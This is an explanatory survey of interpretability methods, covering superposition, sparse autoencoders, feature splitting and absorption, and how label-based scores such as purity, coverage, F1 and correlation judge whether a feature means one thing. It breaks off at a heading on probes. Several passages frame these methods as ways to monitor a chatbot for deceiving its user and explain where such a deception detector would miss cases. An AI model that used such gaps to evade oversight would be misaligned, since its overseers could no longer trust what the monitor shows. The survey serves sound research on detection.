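# Measuring whether a feature means one thing: labels, human and model judgement, probes and causal tests

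## What it means for a feature to mean one thing

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output, such as a prediction of the next word, by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. The numbers in between are the network's activations. Training adjusts the network until its outputs are good, and the activations end up carrying whatever information helped, without a programmer deciding what any of them stands for. Interpretability is the field that tries to work out afterwards what they stand for. One reason to do this is safety. If one number inside a chatbot rose whenever the chatbot was deceiving its user, and only then, an overseer could watch that number. This plan would work only if a single quantity inside a network can stand for a single concept, and if there is a way to tell when it does.

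A *feature* is a single number inside a network that might stand for a concept. (Many papers use "feature" for the concept itself and call the number a latent or a unit.) A neuron is one kind of feature. It is one entry in a list of numbers inside the network, at a point where the network applies a nonlinear function to each entry separately. A feature that stands for one concept is *monosemantic*, and one that stands for several unrelated concepts is *polysemantic*. Many neurons are polysemantic. In the image classifier Inception v1, one neuron responds to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text, so seeing it fire reveals very little about the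 input.

### Superposition

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains how a network can store more concepts than it has neurons, which is called superposition. The paper assumes that each concept has its own direction in the space of activations. The activation vector for an input is then the sum of the directions for the concepts present, each scaled by how strongly its concept is present. The activations of n neurons form an n-dimensional space, which has room for only n directions at right angles to one another. But the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with n, so a network that tolerates small overlaps can store far more than n concepts.

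When a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, reading off one concept picks up traces of the others, which is called interference. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three concepts in two dimensions. Each concept is an arrow of length 1 in a plane, and the arrows are 120 degrees apart. If only the first concept is present, at strength 1, measuring the activation along the three arrows gives 1, −½ and −½. ReLU, a common nonlinear function, sets the negative readings to zero, which leaves the correct strength for every concept. But if all three concepts are present equally, the arrows cancel, and the activation is the same as if none were present.

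So superposition helps only when concepts are sparse, meaning that few of them occur together. Elhage and colleagues saw this in small trained networks. A network with two dimensions for five concepts kept only the two most important when the concepts were present most of the time. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it stored all five, as a pentagon.

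If a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons, the concepts cannot each have their own neuron, so some neurons will be polysemantic. But the presence of polysemantic neurons does not imply that a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons. Shi and colleagues point out that if two concepts are represented by perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, two neurons will each respond to both concepts without any superposition. Bricken and colleagues describe another cause, using the example of a single on-off neuron and four contexts that never occur together, each requiring a different next word. The model's average error (its cross-entropy loss) is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for one context and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training to reduce the error favours the neuron with two meanings.

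### The sparse autoencoder

If concepts are directions that do not line up with neurons, the thing to look for is the directions. The usual tool is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a large dictionary. Let x be the activation vector on some input. The encoder first computes a strength for every feature in the dictionary. For feature i,

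fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the feature's *encoder direction*, and the product eᵢ · x measures how far x points that way. A negative bias bᵢ acts as a threshold, since ReLU turns every negative result into zero. The feature fires when fᵢ is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector from the features that fired:

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + c

Each dᵢ is a *decoder direction*, the vector that feature i adds back, and c is a constant vector. Training adjusts all of these to lower the loss

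‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term measures the error in the SAE's copy of its input. The second is a penalty on feature activity, and λ sets how much accuracy the SAE gives up to have fewer active features. Shrinking every strength and lengthening every decoder direction to match would lower the penalty without changing the copy, so designers hold the decoder directions to length 1. Some designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest strengths on each input. L0 is the average number of features active at once. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features.

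The SAE's training loss includes neither concepts nor the model's output. It rewards an accurate copy built from few active features, and the hope that these features will match concepts depends on the superposition hypothesis being roughly right. Because training doesn't use a feature's effect on the output, Bricken and colleagues treat that effect as an independent check. Each feature also has an encoder direction, which determines when it fires, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction, and nothing in the loss forces the two to represent the same concept.

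### When the concepts are known

Whether a feature stands for one concept is easiest to say when somebody has made up the concepts. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, did just that. They invented 512 concepts, each present with probability 1/64, so that about eight occurred at once. They squeezed them through a random projection into 64 dimensions and trained small networks to recover the originals. To score a neuron, they presented each concept alone at full strength and recorded the response:

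r = strongest response ÷ sum of all positive responses

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. If a neuron's responses to four concepts are 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0, then r = 0.9. If they are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, then r = 0.5. Only a neuron that responds to a single concept reaches 1. Jermyn and colleagues counted a neuron as monosemantic above 0.999, a threshold they call arbitrary. This threshold is also strict, because small responses add up. A neuron that responds to one concept at strength 1 and to each of the other 511 at 0.002 scores just under 0.5, though anyone who looked only at its strongest responses would think it responded to only one concept.

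Networks trained at different learning rates reached the same error but had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. In the most monosemantic network, 503 of the 512 concepts had exactly one monosemantic neuron, five had two, and the other four had neurons that scored between 0.9 and 0.999. A network's performance therefore does not indicate whether its parts have single meanings.

Computing the ratio requires a complete list of the concepts and inputs that each contain exactly one of them. Nobody has either for a language model. Even in the toy case, the test doesn't show whether a neuron is the only one for its concept, since five concepts have two neurons each and all of those neurons pass.

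### Four readings

Without the list, "this feature means one thing" breaks up into at least four claims, and a different kind of measure tests each.

- **It fires for one labelled concept.** Researchers compare its firing with data in which someone has marked where the concept occurs, and ask how much of the firing is on target (purity) and how much of the target makes it fire (coverage).
- **Its firing fits one short description.** A person or a language model reads the description and predicts when the feature will fire.
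- **Changing it has one effect.** Researchers set it to zero or force it up while the model runs, and compare the outputs.
- **It is the only feature for its concept.** They look for duplicates elsewhere in the dictionary, for instance by asking whether a simple classifier for the concept improves when it may use a second feature.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, insist on distinguishing monosemanticity (one concept per feature) from non-redundancy (one feature per concept). A dictionary can have either property without the other.

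Suppose an SAE feature fires on the names of weekdays. In a labelled sample, 98 of every 100 words that set it off are weekday names, so its purity is high. But it never fires on "Friday", so a judge who has only the description "names of weekdays" will be wrong about that word every time. "Weekday names except Friday" fits and is short, but hardly anyone would have proposed it as a concept. If we force the feature up while the model writes, more weekdays appear, and the prose also drifts into the language of office email, where weekdays are common. The dictionary also contains another feature that fires on weekdays in timetables. The feature therefore passes the test of purity and falls a little short on having a simple description. It fails the other two tests, because it has more than one effect and is not the only feature for weekdays.

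Different tests can also disagree about whether a real feature means one thing. Bricken and colleagues report one that fires most strongly on "the" in mathematical text but also on adjectives such as "special". These inputs look mixed, but the feature has a consistent effect, raising the probability of noun phrases, such as "denominator", that could follow either. Their better-known feature for Arabic script has a different problem. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) on which this feature fires, and 98% when it fires strongly. Setting it to zero makes the model worse at predicting Arabic script. But it doesn't fire on the prefix "al-", the Arabic for "the", where a different Arabic feature fires instead. Bricken and colleagues treat specificity as the more important property because they want to rule out features with unrelated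 meanings. That seems right when the concern is a feature that mixes cats and cars, but an overseer watching for deception has more reason to worry about cases where the feature fails to fire.

### Granularity, splitting and absorption

Even the first of the four claims has no absolute answer, because somebody has to decide what counts as one concept. Under the toy-model ratio, a neuron that responds equally to dogs and cats, and to nothing else, scores 1 if the list of concepts has a single entry for pets and 0.5 if it has separate entries for dogs and cats. Zhang and Wang therefore define monosemanticity only for a set of concepts fixed at a stated granularity. Nobody has the full set for a language model, so the evidence is indirect and depends on the granularity chosen.

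Some answers are still better than others. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) describes a feature in an SAE of 4,096 features that fires on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers, Kafka's *Metamorphosis* and questions about the robots of the Transformers franchise. The label "things to do with transforming" covers the list only by using "transforming" in several senses. In an SAE 32 times as large, the robots and the electrical devices have features of their own.

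*Feature splitting* occurs when one concept is spread over several features, typically as the dictionary grows. In the smallest SAE of Bricken and colleagues, one feature covers base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In the next size up, three features cover it. One responds more to letters and another more to digits. The third followed no obvious rule until the researchers noticed that it responds to base64 that encodes ordinary text. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found two features for words that begin with L, one for the capital and one for the lowercase letter. They do not consider this split necessarily a problem, since both features are easy to identify.

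But splitting doesn't necessarily reveal finer concepts in the model. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues, who drew data from two round clusters in 100 dimensions. The loss, which combines error and a sparsity penalty, was lower for a dictionary of 1,000 features than for the best dictionary of two, over a wide range of penalties. The extra features came from minimizing this loss and had no counterpart in the data.

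*Feature absorption* is harder to notice. A general feature fails to fire on cases that a more specific feature has taken over. Chanin and colleagues trace it to the charge for activity. The word "short" always starts with S. Let w₁ be the arrow for "starts with S" and w₂ the arrow for "short", at right angles and of length 1, so that the activation on "short" is w₁ + w₂. An SAE with one honest feature for each concept fires both, at a cost of 2. Now change the directions as follows:

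- "starts with S": encoder w₁ − w₂, decoder w₁
- "short": encoder w₂, decoder w₁ + w₂

On "short", the first feature now computes 1 − 1 = 0 and stays off, the second fires alone, and the copy is still exactly w₁ + w₂. The penalty falls to 1, or to 1.41 if the decoder directions are held to length 1. Nothing changes for any other word that starts with S.

Chanin and colleagues found this arrangement in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. One feature looked like a detector of words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines purity and coverage, and 1 is perfect). It did not activate on "short", where a feature for that word activated instead. Setting the "short" feature to zero hurt the model's ability to name the first letter far more than removing any other feature did. The damage disappeared when the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from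 the "short" feature's decoder direction before setting the feature to zero. They found absorption in all of the hundreds of SAEs they tested, but only tested for it on this spelling task.

The "short" feature detects one thing but writes two, and a label or description of when it fires doesn't reveal the second. The invented weekday feature would be a similar case if a separate "Friday" feature were adding the weekday direction in its place.

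### Whether there are units to find

Splitting and absorption might be defects in a tool for finding real features. A deeper doubt is whether networks consist of discrete, nameable features at all. There is plenty of evidence that networks represent *many* concepts as directions. The *strong feature hypothesis* is the further claim that everything a network computes with is such a direction. Much of the work on SAEs also assumes, often without stating it, that a person will be able to understand each direction on its own.

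Some of what a network computes may not fit the idea of a feature with one meaning. A program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, a discrete variable that corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. A network might contain variables like that, and no number of example texts would reveal what they mean. Other knowledge may have no variable at all. A chess engine that picks a move by searching ahead has, in some sense, a reason for its choice, but that reason need not be stored anywhere inside it. A feature's meaning may also depend on context, so that it has one role in one sentence and a broader role in another.

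A larger set of features is also not always better. Shapes that come in three colours and three forms can be described with six features, two of them active at a time. An SAE with room for nine features can instead give each combination, such as "blue square", its own feature, with only one active at a time. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* and look for the same effect in real SAEs. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

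To test completeness, they moved features from a larger SAE into a smaller one trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. When a feature had no close counterpart in the smaller SAE, adding it tended to improve the reconstruction of the activations, so the smaller SAE had been missing information. For example, an SAE with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", and an SAE with 768 had nothing similar. To test atomicity, they trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. It split the direction for "Einstein" into parts including science, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words that begin with a capital E. Given only descriptions of such parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

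The second result is weaker than the first. The parts account for only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and Shi and colleagues object that the procedure decomposes the SAE's weights without testing activations or interventions. Splitting the "Einstein" direction into parts does not show that GPT-2 forms it by combining those parts.

Peng and colleagues have since found contrary evidence. In their SAEs of 4,096 features, about 70% of the decoder directions had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 features. They also explain why a general feature might vanish and return as SAEs grow. Suppose the model has separate directions for pet, dog and cat. An SAE with only one feature available for them learns roughly "pet". With two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so the general feature disappears. With three, it can learn each direction separately. A feature for words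 that begin with "a" did fade and return in this way, but it no longer faded when the smaller SAEs could use more features at once. This suggests that too strict a limit on the number of active features causes much of the splitting.

This is evidence against the view that SAE features are arbitrary, but it does not show that there is a canonical set. Two directions counted as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, which allows an angle of about 45 degrees between them, and about 30% of the directions still had no match. The models were embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector rather than generating text, so the result may not hold for the inner layers of a chatbot.

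Leask and colleagues themselves argue that a decomposition can be useful without being unique, and they recommend trying SAEs of several sizes and keeping the one that suits the task. For example, a single feature for words beginning with L is more useful for checking whether a model registers the first letter, while splitting it in two is more useful for studying how the model handles capital letters. Bricken and colleagues likewise leave open whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

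## Scores computed against labelled data

Researchers compare a feature's firing with labels, which can come from people, an existing dataset or a language model that reads each text. A label can apply to a whole text, a single token or a patch of an image. Most labels are yes or no while activations are numbers, so many scores need a threshold above which the feature counts as firing. For SAE features the threshold is usually zero. Many neurons are active to some degree on most inputs, so researchers often count only a neuron's strongest activations.

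### A worked example

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 texts, 100 carry the label "deception". An SAE feature fires on 80 of the texts. Of these, 60 carry the label, and the other 20 are about stage magic. The middle column of the table below is calculated from these counts. The last column uses a wider label, discussed later.

| Score | Formula | "deception" | "deception or stage magic" |
|---|---|---|---|
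| Purity | labelled texts that fire ÷ all texts that fire | 60/80 = 0.75 | 80/80 = 1.00 |
| Coverage | labelled texts that fire ÷ all labelled texts | 60/100 = 0.60 | 80/150 = 0.53 |
| F1 | 2 × purity × coverage ÷ (purity + coverage) | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Intersection over union (IoU) | texts with both ÷ texts with at least one | 60/120 = 0.50 | 80/150 = 0.53 |
| Accuracy | texts where firing and label agree ÷ all texts | 0.994 | 0.993 |

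F1 and IoU are low if either purity or coverage is low. They always rank features the same way, because F1 = 2 × IoU ÷ (1 + IoU). Accuracy is the highest number in the column but the least informative. A feature that never fired would have an accuracy of 0.99, since 9,900 of the texts are not deceptive.

Two further scores use the strength of the activations as well. For *average precision*, sort the texts from the strongest activation to the weakest and go down the list. At each labelled text, compute the purity of the list so far, and at the end average these values. If the list begins deception, deception, magic, deception, and there are only three deceptive texts, the values are 1, 1 and 3/4, and the average precision is 0.92. It is also known as the area under the precision–recall curve, or AUPRC. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) uses it to score features of image models because each category makes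 up such a small part of the data. *Correlation* (Pearson's) measures how closely activations and labels rise and fall together:

r = average of (a − ā)(c − c̄) ÷ (σₐ σ_c)

Here a is the activation on an input, c is the label (1 or 0), ā and c̄ are their averages over all inputs, and σₐ and σ_c are their standard deviations. If the deception feature's activation is 1 when it fires and 0 when it doesn't, r is 0.67.

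Papers differ in which score they call precision and which they call recall, so their results are easy to misread. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) treats the feature as the prediction and the label as the truth, so purity is called precision and coverage is called recall. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) treats the label as a prediction of when the feature will fire, so its "recall" is purity and its "precision" is coverage. F1, IoU, accuracy and correlation are the same under both conventions.

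Suppose that the data contain 50 texts about stage magic, none of them among the 100 deceptive ones, and that someone widens the label to "deception or stage magic". Purity rises to 1.00 and coverage falls to 0.53. The feature hasn't changed, and an overseer who wanted a deception detector still has 20 false alarms and 40 misses. Whether the feature appears to mean one thing therefore depends on the vocabulary, the list of available labels. Any polysemantic feature can get perfect purity if the label covers everything it responds to. The neuron in Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and car fronts would score well against the label "cat face or car front". A high score shows that a feature means one thing only if the label itself means one thing, which the scores don't measure.

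Purity also takes far fewer labels to measure than coverage. It requires labels for only the 80 texts on which the feature fires, whereas coverage depends on how many of the other 9,920 are deceptive. A random sample of 1,000 of those would contain about four of the 40 misses on average, but might well contain one or eight, so the estimate of coverage could be anywhere from 0.43 to 0.86. Oikarinen and colleagues give the amount of labelling needed for coverage as a main reason why studies with human raters have usually measured only purity.

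### Network Dissection and the class selectivity index

The systematic use of labels began with image classifiers. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) merged several image collections into a dataset called Broden, with labels for more than a thousand colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels where the concept appears. They scored units in convolutional networks, where each unit scans the whole image and produces a coarse map of where it is active. They enlarged this map to the size of the image and kept only the strongest 0.5% of the unit's activations over the dataset. They then computed the IoU between the remaining area and the area labelled with each concept. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the IoU was above 0.04, and if several concepts passed, they kept the one with the highest score.

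A cut-off of 0.04 is very lenient. If the unit's area and the concept's area are equal, the unit passes when only about 8% of its firing falls on the concept. But a strict cut-off would put common concepts at a disadvantage, because a unit that is on for 0.5% of the image area can't score above 0.1 for a concept that fills 5% of it, even if all of its firing falls on the concept. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. The method is therefore better suited to comparing networks than to showing that a particular unit has a single meaning.

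They also checked the labels with human raters, who saw 15 images with a unit's most active regions highlighted and judged whether a phrase described most of those regions. In the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the descriptions people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 82% of the human descriptions but only 37% of the automatic labels, because Broden had too few words for simple colours and textures. These percentages cover only units that people had already found interpretable.

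One of their experiments bears on whether a single unit is the right place to look for a concept. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units of that last layer, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. The rotated layer holds the same information, and a network could compute the same outputs from it, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. So the matches depended on the particular directions that the original units represent.

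Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted a score from neuroscience that needs no threshold, the class selectivity index:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) ÷ (μ_max + μ_rest)

The class selectivity index measures how much more strongly a unit responds to one class of images than to the others. It is (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest), where μ_max is the unit's highest mean activation for any class and μ_rest is its mean activation over all the other classes. A unit that averages 3 on its best class and 1 on the rest scores 0.5. The index is 0 if the unit responds to all classes equally and 1 if it responds to only one.

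Morcos and colleagues note that a unit with a little information about every class gets a low score. The index can also be high for a unit with two meanings, which is a worse problem when testing for a single meaning. Suppose a unit responds equally to two classes out of 1,000 and to nothing else. The response to the second class is averaged over 999 classes, so μ_rest is about 0.001 and the index is 0.998. The ratio that Jermyn and colleagues used for their toy networks would be 0.5 for the same unit, since it sums the other responses instead of averaging them.

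### Labels for SAE features

The same comparison works for SAEs. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used bird photographs labelled for details such as breast pattern, and everyday scenes labelled for the objects in them. For each label, they looked for the SAE feature with the highest F1. They also tried groups of up to three features, counting a group as firing if any member fired. To build a group, they picked the feature that best matched the labelled images, removed the images it covered, and looked for another feature to match the rest, until F1 stopped improving. Groups consistently did better than single features, as expected from feature splitting.

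Picking the best of thousands of features will turn up some good matches by luck. Even an SAE with random weights had features that matched labels, and its score rose with dictionary size. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the random SAE's score from the trained one's. Without that correction, a larger SAE could look more interpretable just because it has more features to choose from. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats choosing a concept for a neuron as learning from a sample. It derives limits on how much the match can differ on new data and gives a way to report a set of plausible concepts instead of a single best one.

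When a feature scores badly on real data, the labels may be at fault. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso excluded this possibility by building artificial activations from 16,384 invented concepts, so they knew exactly when each concept was present. Some concepts tended to occur together, and some were special cases of others. Each had its own direction, as the theory behind SAEs assumes. They trained SAEs with 4,096 features and scored each feature against the concept whose direction was closest to its decoder direction. The best SAE design reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Some mixing of concepts was to be expected because the SAEs had only a quarter as many features as there were concepts, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that SAEs for real language models also have fewer features than there are concepts.

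They also found that SAEs with a higher L0 had better coverage but worse purity, so both scores depend partly on a setting the researcher chose, as well as on how the model represents the concept.

### Which scores notice a wrong label

Oikarinen and colleagues set out to test the many formulas in use. They first showed that the evaluations in 19 earlier studies have a common form. Each takes a list of a unit's activations and a list of how much the concept is present in the same inputs, and computes a number from them. The studies differ in their formula, their dataset, the source of their labels, and whether the labels apply to whole inputs or to smaller pieces such as tokens and pixels. For example, showing people the inputs that most strongly activate a neuron and asking whether a description fits them measures purity.

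Their motivating example has six pictures, of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron that fires on the dogs and the cat. The right label is "pet". But "animal", which is too general, also has a purity of 1, because everything that sets off the neuron is an animal. "Dog", which is too specific, has a coverage of 1, because the neuron fires on every dog. So neither score is enough on its own to identify the right label. IoU is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

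Two tests generalize this example, each starting with a neuron and its correct label. The *missing-labels test* deletes half of the positive labels at random, which imitates a label that is too specific. The *extra-labels test* doubles the number of positive labels by adding random false positives, which imitates a label that is too general. A useful score should fall in both cases. Oikarinen and colleagues counted how often each score fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. They tested neurons and probes in eight settings, covering image classifiers and two versions of GPT-2, as well as simulated neurons that matched their concept perfectly. To pass, a score had to fall by that much for more than 90% of the neurons on both tests, in the real networks (averaged over the eight settings) and in the simulation. The table gives the results for the real networks.

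| Score | What it measures | Fell with missing labels | Fell with extra labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | see above | 99% | 100% | pass |
| Cosine similarity | correlation without subtracting the averages | 99% | 99% | pass |
| AUPRC | average precision, with the label predicting the firing | 96% | 99% | pass |
| F1 | see above | 94% | 100% | pass |
| IoU | see above | 94% | 100% | pass |
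| Inverse AUPRC | average precision, with the activation predicting the label | 99% | 96% | borderline |
| WPMI | how much likelier the concept is when the unit fires, on a log scale | 96% | 59% | borderline |
| Purity | see above | 99% | 0% | fail |
| Coverage | see above | 46% | 100% | fail |
| Accuracy | see above | 24% | 70% | fail |
| Balanced accuracy | average of the accuracy on firing and on silent inputs | 99% | 54% | fail |
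| Inverse balanced accuracy | average of the accuracy on labelled and on unlabelled inputs | 64% | 100% | fail |
| AUC | chance that a firing input ranks above a silent one by label | 95% | 59% | fail |
| Inverse AUC | chance that a labelled input ranks above an unlabelled one by activation | 53% | 100% | fail |
| Mean activation difference | average activation with the label minus average without it | 60% | 99% | fail |
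| Spearman correlation | correlation of ranks | 64% | 49% | fail |
| Correlation, top-and-random | correlation on a sample, half of it the strongest inputs | 88% | 60% | fail |
| Spearman, top-and-random | rank correlation on the same kind of sample | 80% | 60% | fail |

Adding labels never lowers purity, because any text that the feature fires on and that already has the label keeps it. Deleting labels at random leaves coverage, the share of labelled texts on which the feature fires, about the same, so it rises roughly as often as it falls. The average precision in the worked example is the same measure as inverse AUPRC in the table. It failed only in the simulation, and only when the concept was present in about half of the inputs, which is rare for an SAE feature.

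Accuracy and AUC are poor scores for rare concepts because they barely fall when many of the positive labels are wrong. Suppose a feature fires on 10 texts out of 10,000, exactly those that contain its concept, and ten other texts are labelled by mistake, so that half of the positive labels are wrong. Accuracy falls from 1 to 0.999, because the feature and the label still agree on 9,990 texts. AUC compares the labels of a random firing text and a random silent one, counting a tie as half. Only ten of the 9,990 silent texts have the label, so AUC falls to about 0.9995. IoU drops to 0.5 and F1 to 0.67, however rare the concept is. The scores differ because accuracy and AUC count the silent, unlabelled texts that make up most of the data as successes, while F1 and IoU leave them out.

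The same effect appears in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data. The simple classifiers they trained to detect the invented concepts had an average AUC of 0.9999 and an average accuracy of 0.9998, but their average F1 was 0.974, which could mean that 2% of detections were false and 3% of occurrences were missed. In the tests by Oikarinen and colleagues, more of the scores passed on a bird dataset in which every concept appeared in at least 5% of the images. SAE training makes features fire rarely, so evaluations of SAE features should not rely on accuracy or AUC.

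Some of this evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Nobody knew the correct labels for neurons in hidden layers, so Oikarinen and colleagues used the label with the highest IoU for each neuron, which gives IoU an advantage. The figures are also averages, and in the output layer of one scene classifier, F1 fell for only 57% of neurons when labels were missing. But the argument about rare concepts is arithmetic and doesn't depend on these choices. The five passing scores also passed on an image classifier when the test replaced the random changes with real categories from a dictionary of word meanings, such as a broader class of animal. As Oikarinen and colleagues stress, passing is a minimum requirement, so it doesn't show that a score is good.

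They therefore ran a second kind of test, on neurons whose function is known. Each neuron in a classifier's output layer is trained to stand for one class. With each metric, they scored every neuron against every label, then measured, again by average precision, how consistently the correct pairs ranked above the incorrect ones. A perfect result would be 1, and random guessing would be close to 0. Over ten set-ups, the average was 0.88 for correlation, 0.87 for cosine similarity, 0.84 for AUPRC, 0.81 for F1 and IoU, 0.67 for purity, and only 0.09 for Spearman correlation.

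Purity's score depends heavily on the vocabulary of labels, which its average doesn't show. With only the 1,000 ImageNet classes as labels, purity separated right labels from wrong ones almost perfectly, scoring 0.999. When Oikarinen and colleagues added broader categories and neurons to match, purity's score fell to 0.08, while correlation's fell only from 1.00 to 0.94. A neuron for one breed of dog has as high a purity for "dog" as for the breed, so purity doesn't distinguish the two labels.

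Cosine similarity did well here, but it changes when a constant is added to every activation. Adding 1 to every activation of a set of neurons brought cosine similarity below 0.05 on this test, even though the shift is unimportant because the next layer can subtract it. Correlation is unaffected by the shift, so Oikarinen and colleagues recommend it instead. They suspect that scores based on activation strengths did better than F1 because a yes-or-no threshold discards information and no single threshold suits every neuron. They also warn that output neurons may differ from hidden ones, so the ranking of scores is less certain than the failures.

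### Does the feature fire when it should?

A feature that rarely fires on the wrong inputs may still miss many examples of its concept. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) makes this point about inputs unlike the training data, where a feature may not fire on unfamiliar things but still detect its own concept poorly. Measuring how often a feature misses its concept requires a label, and most SAE features have only a description guessed by a language model. If the feature doesn't fire on a text that fits the description, either the feature or the description could be at fault.

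Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, test a feature without using a written description of it. They collect 15 short passages on which the feature fires and ask a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to write ten new texts of the same kind. If the passages are about watermelons, for instance, the new texts would mention watermelons in other settings. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new texts on which it fires. When Tian and colleagues added automatically generated descriptions to the prompt, the features fired less often on the new texts, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

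The tested features came from an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma-2-2B. Most had high sensitivity. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated test of interpretability, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 fired on at most a fifth. Across all the features tested, the correlation between sensitivity and interpretability was only 0.24. A feature can therefore seem interpretable from its examples and still fail to fire on many similar texts.

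Tian and colleagues tested whether the new texts were just bad imitations by having annotators compare 102 texts with a feature's real examples, without telling them where each text came from. The annotators rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate their feature as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it. They rated only one of the 62 failed texts as unrelated. This is good evidence that the features, rather than the texts, usually cause the failures.

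It is less clear how common the problem is. The 82 features are 6% of the interpretable ones, and ten texts per feature is a small sample. A feature that fires on 80% of such texts would still score 0.5 or less about 3% of the time, so some of the 82 may have scored low by chance, though hardly any of the 23. The selection of features, however, would tend to make the problem look rarer than it is. Tian and colleagues left out features that fired too rarely to supply 15 examples from two million tokens, and features that often stopped firing when a passage was cut short. That removed 79% of the features in this SAE. Features for things that are rare, or that only a long context reveals, could easily be among them, and deception may be both.

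Average sensitivity was lower in larger SAEs, at 0.92 to 0.94 for those with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. The same trend appeared in smaller SAEs of seven different designs. Feature absorption is one likely cause, since a larger SAE has more of the specific features that produce it.

Sensitivity resembles coverage and, like coverage, does not penalize a feature for firing on unrelated texts. A feature that fired on every text would have a sensitivity of 1. Because the new texts imitate the examples, a feature that fires only on deception in business emails could also get a perfect score while missing all other deception.

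Oikarinen and colleagues describe a related bias in tests that mix generated texts with ordinary ones. Such tests typically label every text the language model wrote on request as containing the concept, and every ordinary text as not containing it. Some ordinary texts will contain the concept, so the labels are incomplete, just as in the missing-labels test. Researchers then tend to choose scores that missing labels don't affect, such as inverse AUC or the mean activation difference, but these scores favour descriptions that are too specific. As one remedy, Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring coverage on generated texts and purity on ordinary ones, then combining the two into F1.

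### What labels leave out

A labelled dataset can only show whether a unit matches concepts that somebody labelled. Bau and colleagues point out that a unit will score badly if it detects something absent from Broden, even if its meaning is clear. According to *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), only about a quarter of the concepts in the dataset had a matching unit, but the network may represent the others across many units.

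Language models can label almost anything, but their labels depend on their instructions. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats a language model's labels as the ground truth about which features' concepts are present in a text. The model's instructions are to mark a concept as present if the text has the property "or is related to the feature's concept". A labeller following that rule might well label stage magic as deception, and the purity of the feature in the worked example would then rise towards its value under the wider label.

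A feature may also match a label because it detects something that accompanies the concept. If most spotted birds in a set of photographs sit in the same kind of tree, a feature for the tree will match the label "spotted". Klotz and colleagues tested for this with an image generator, which changed one attribute of a photograph, such as turning a plain breast into a spotted one, and kept everything else the same. They then checked whether the features that matched that attribute switched on or off accordingly. For one common SAE design, the match with the bird labels kept improving up to 2,048 features, while the response to the edits peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. On the everyday scenes, SAEs whose groups of features matched the labels better responded hardly any better to the edits.

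Even a feature that responds correctly to every edit might have no influence on what the network does. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* objects to Network Dissection on the grounds that a unit's overlap with a labelled region doesn't show whether removing the unit would change how the network handles the concept. Morcos and colleagues removed units and found that a unit's class selectivity poorly predicted how much the network depended on it.

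## Scores from probes on one feature or many

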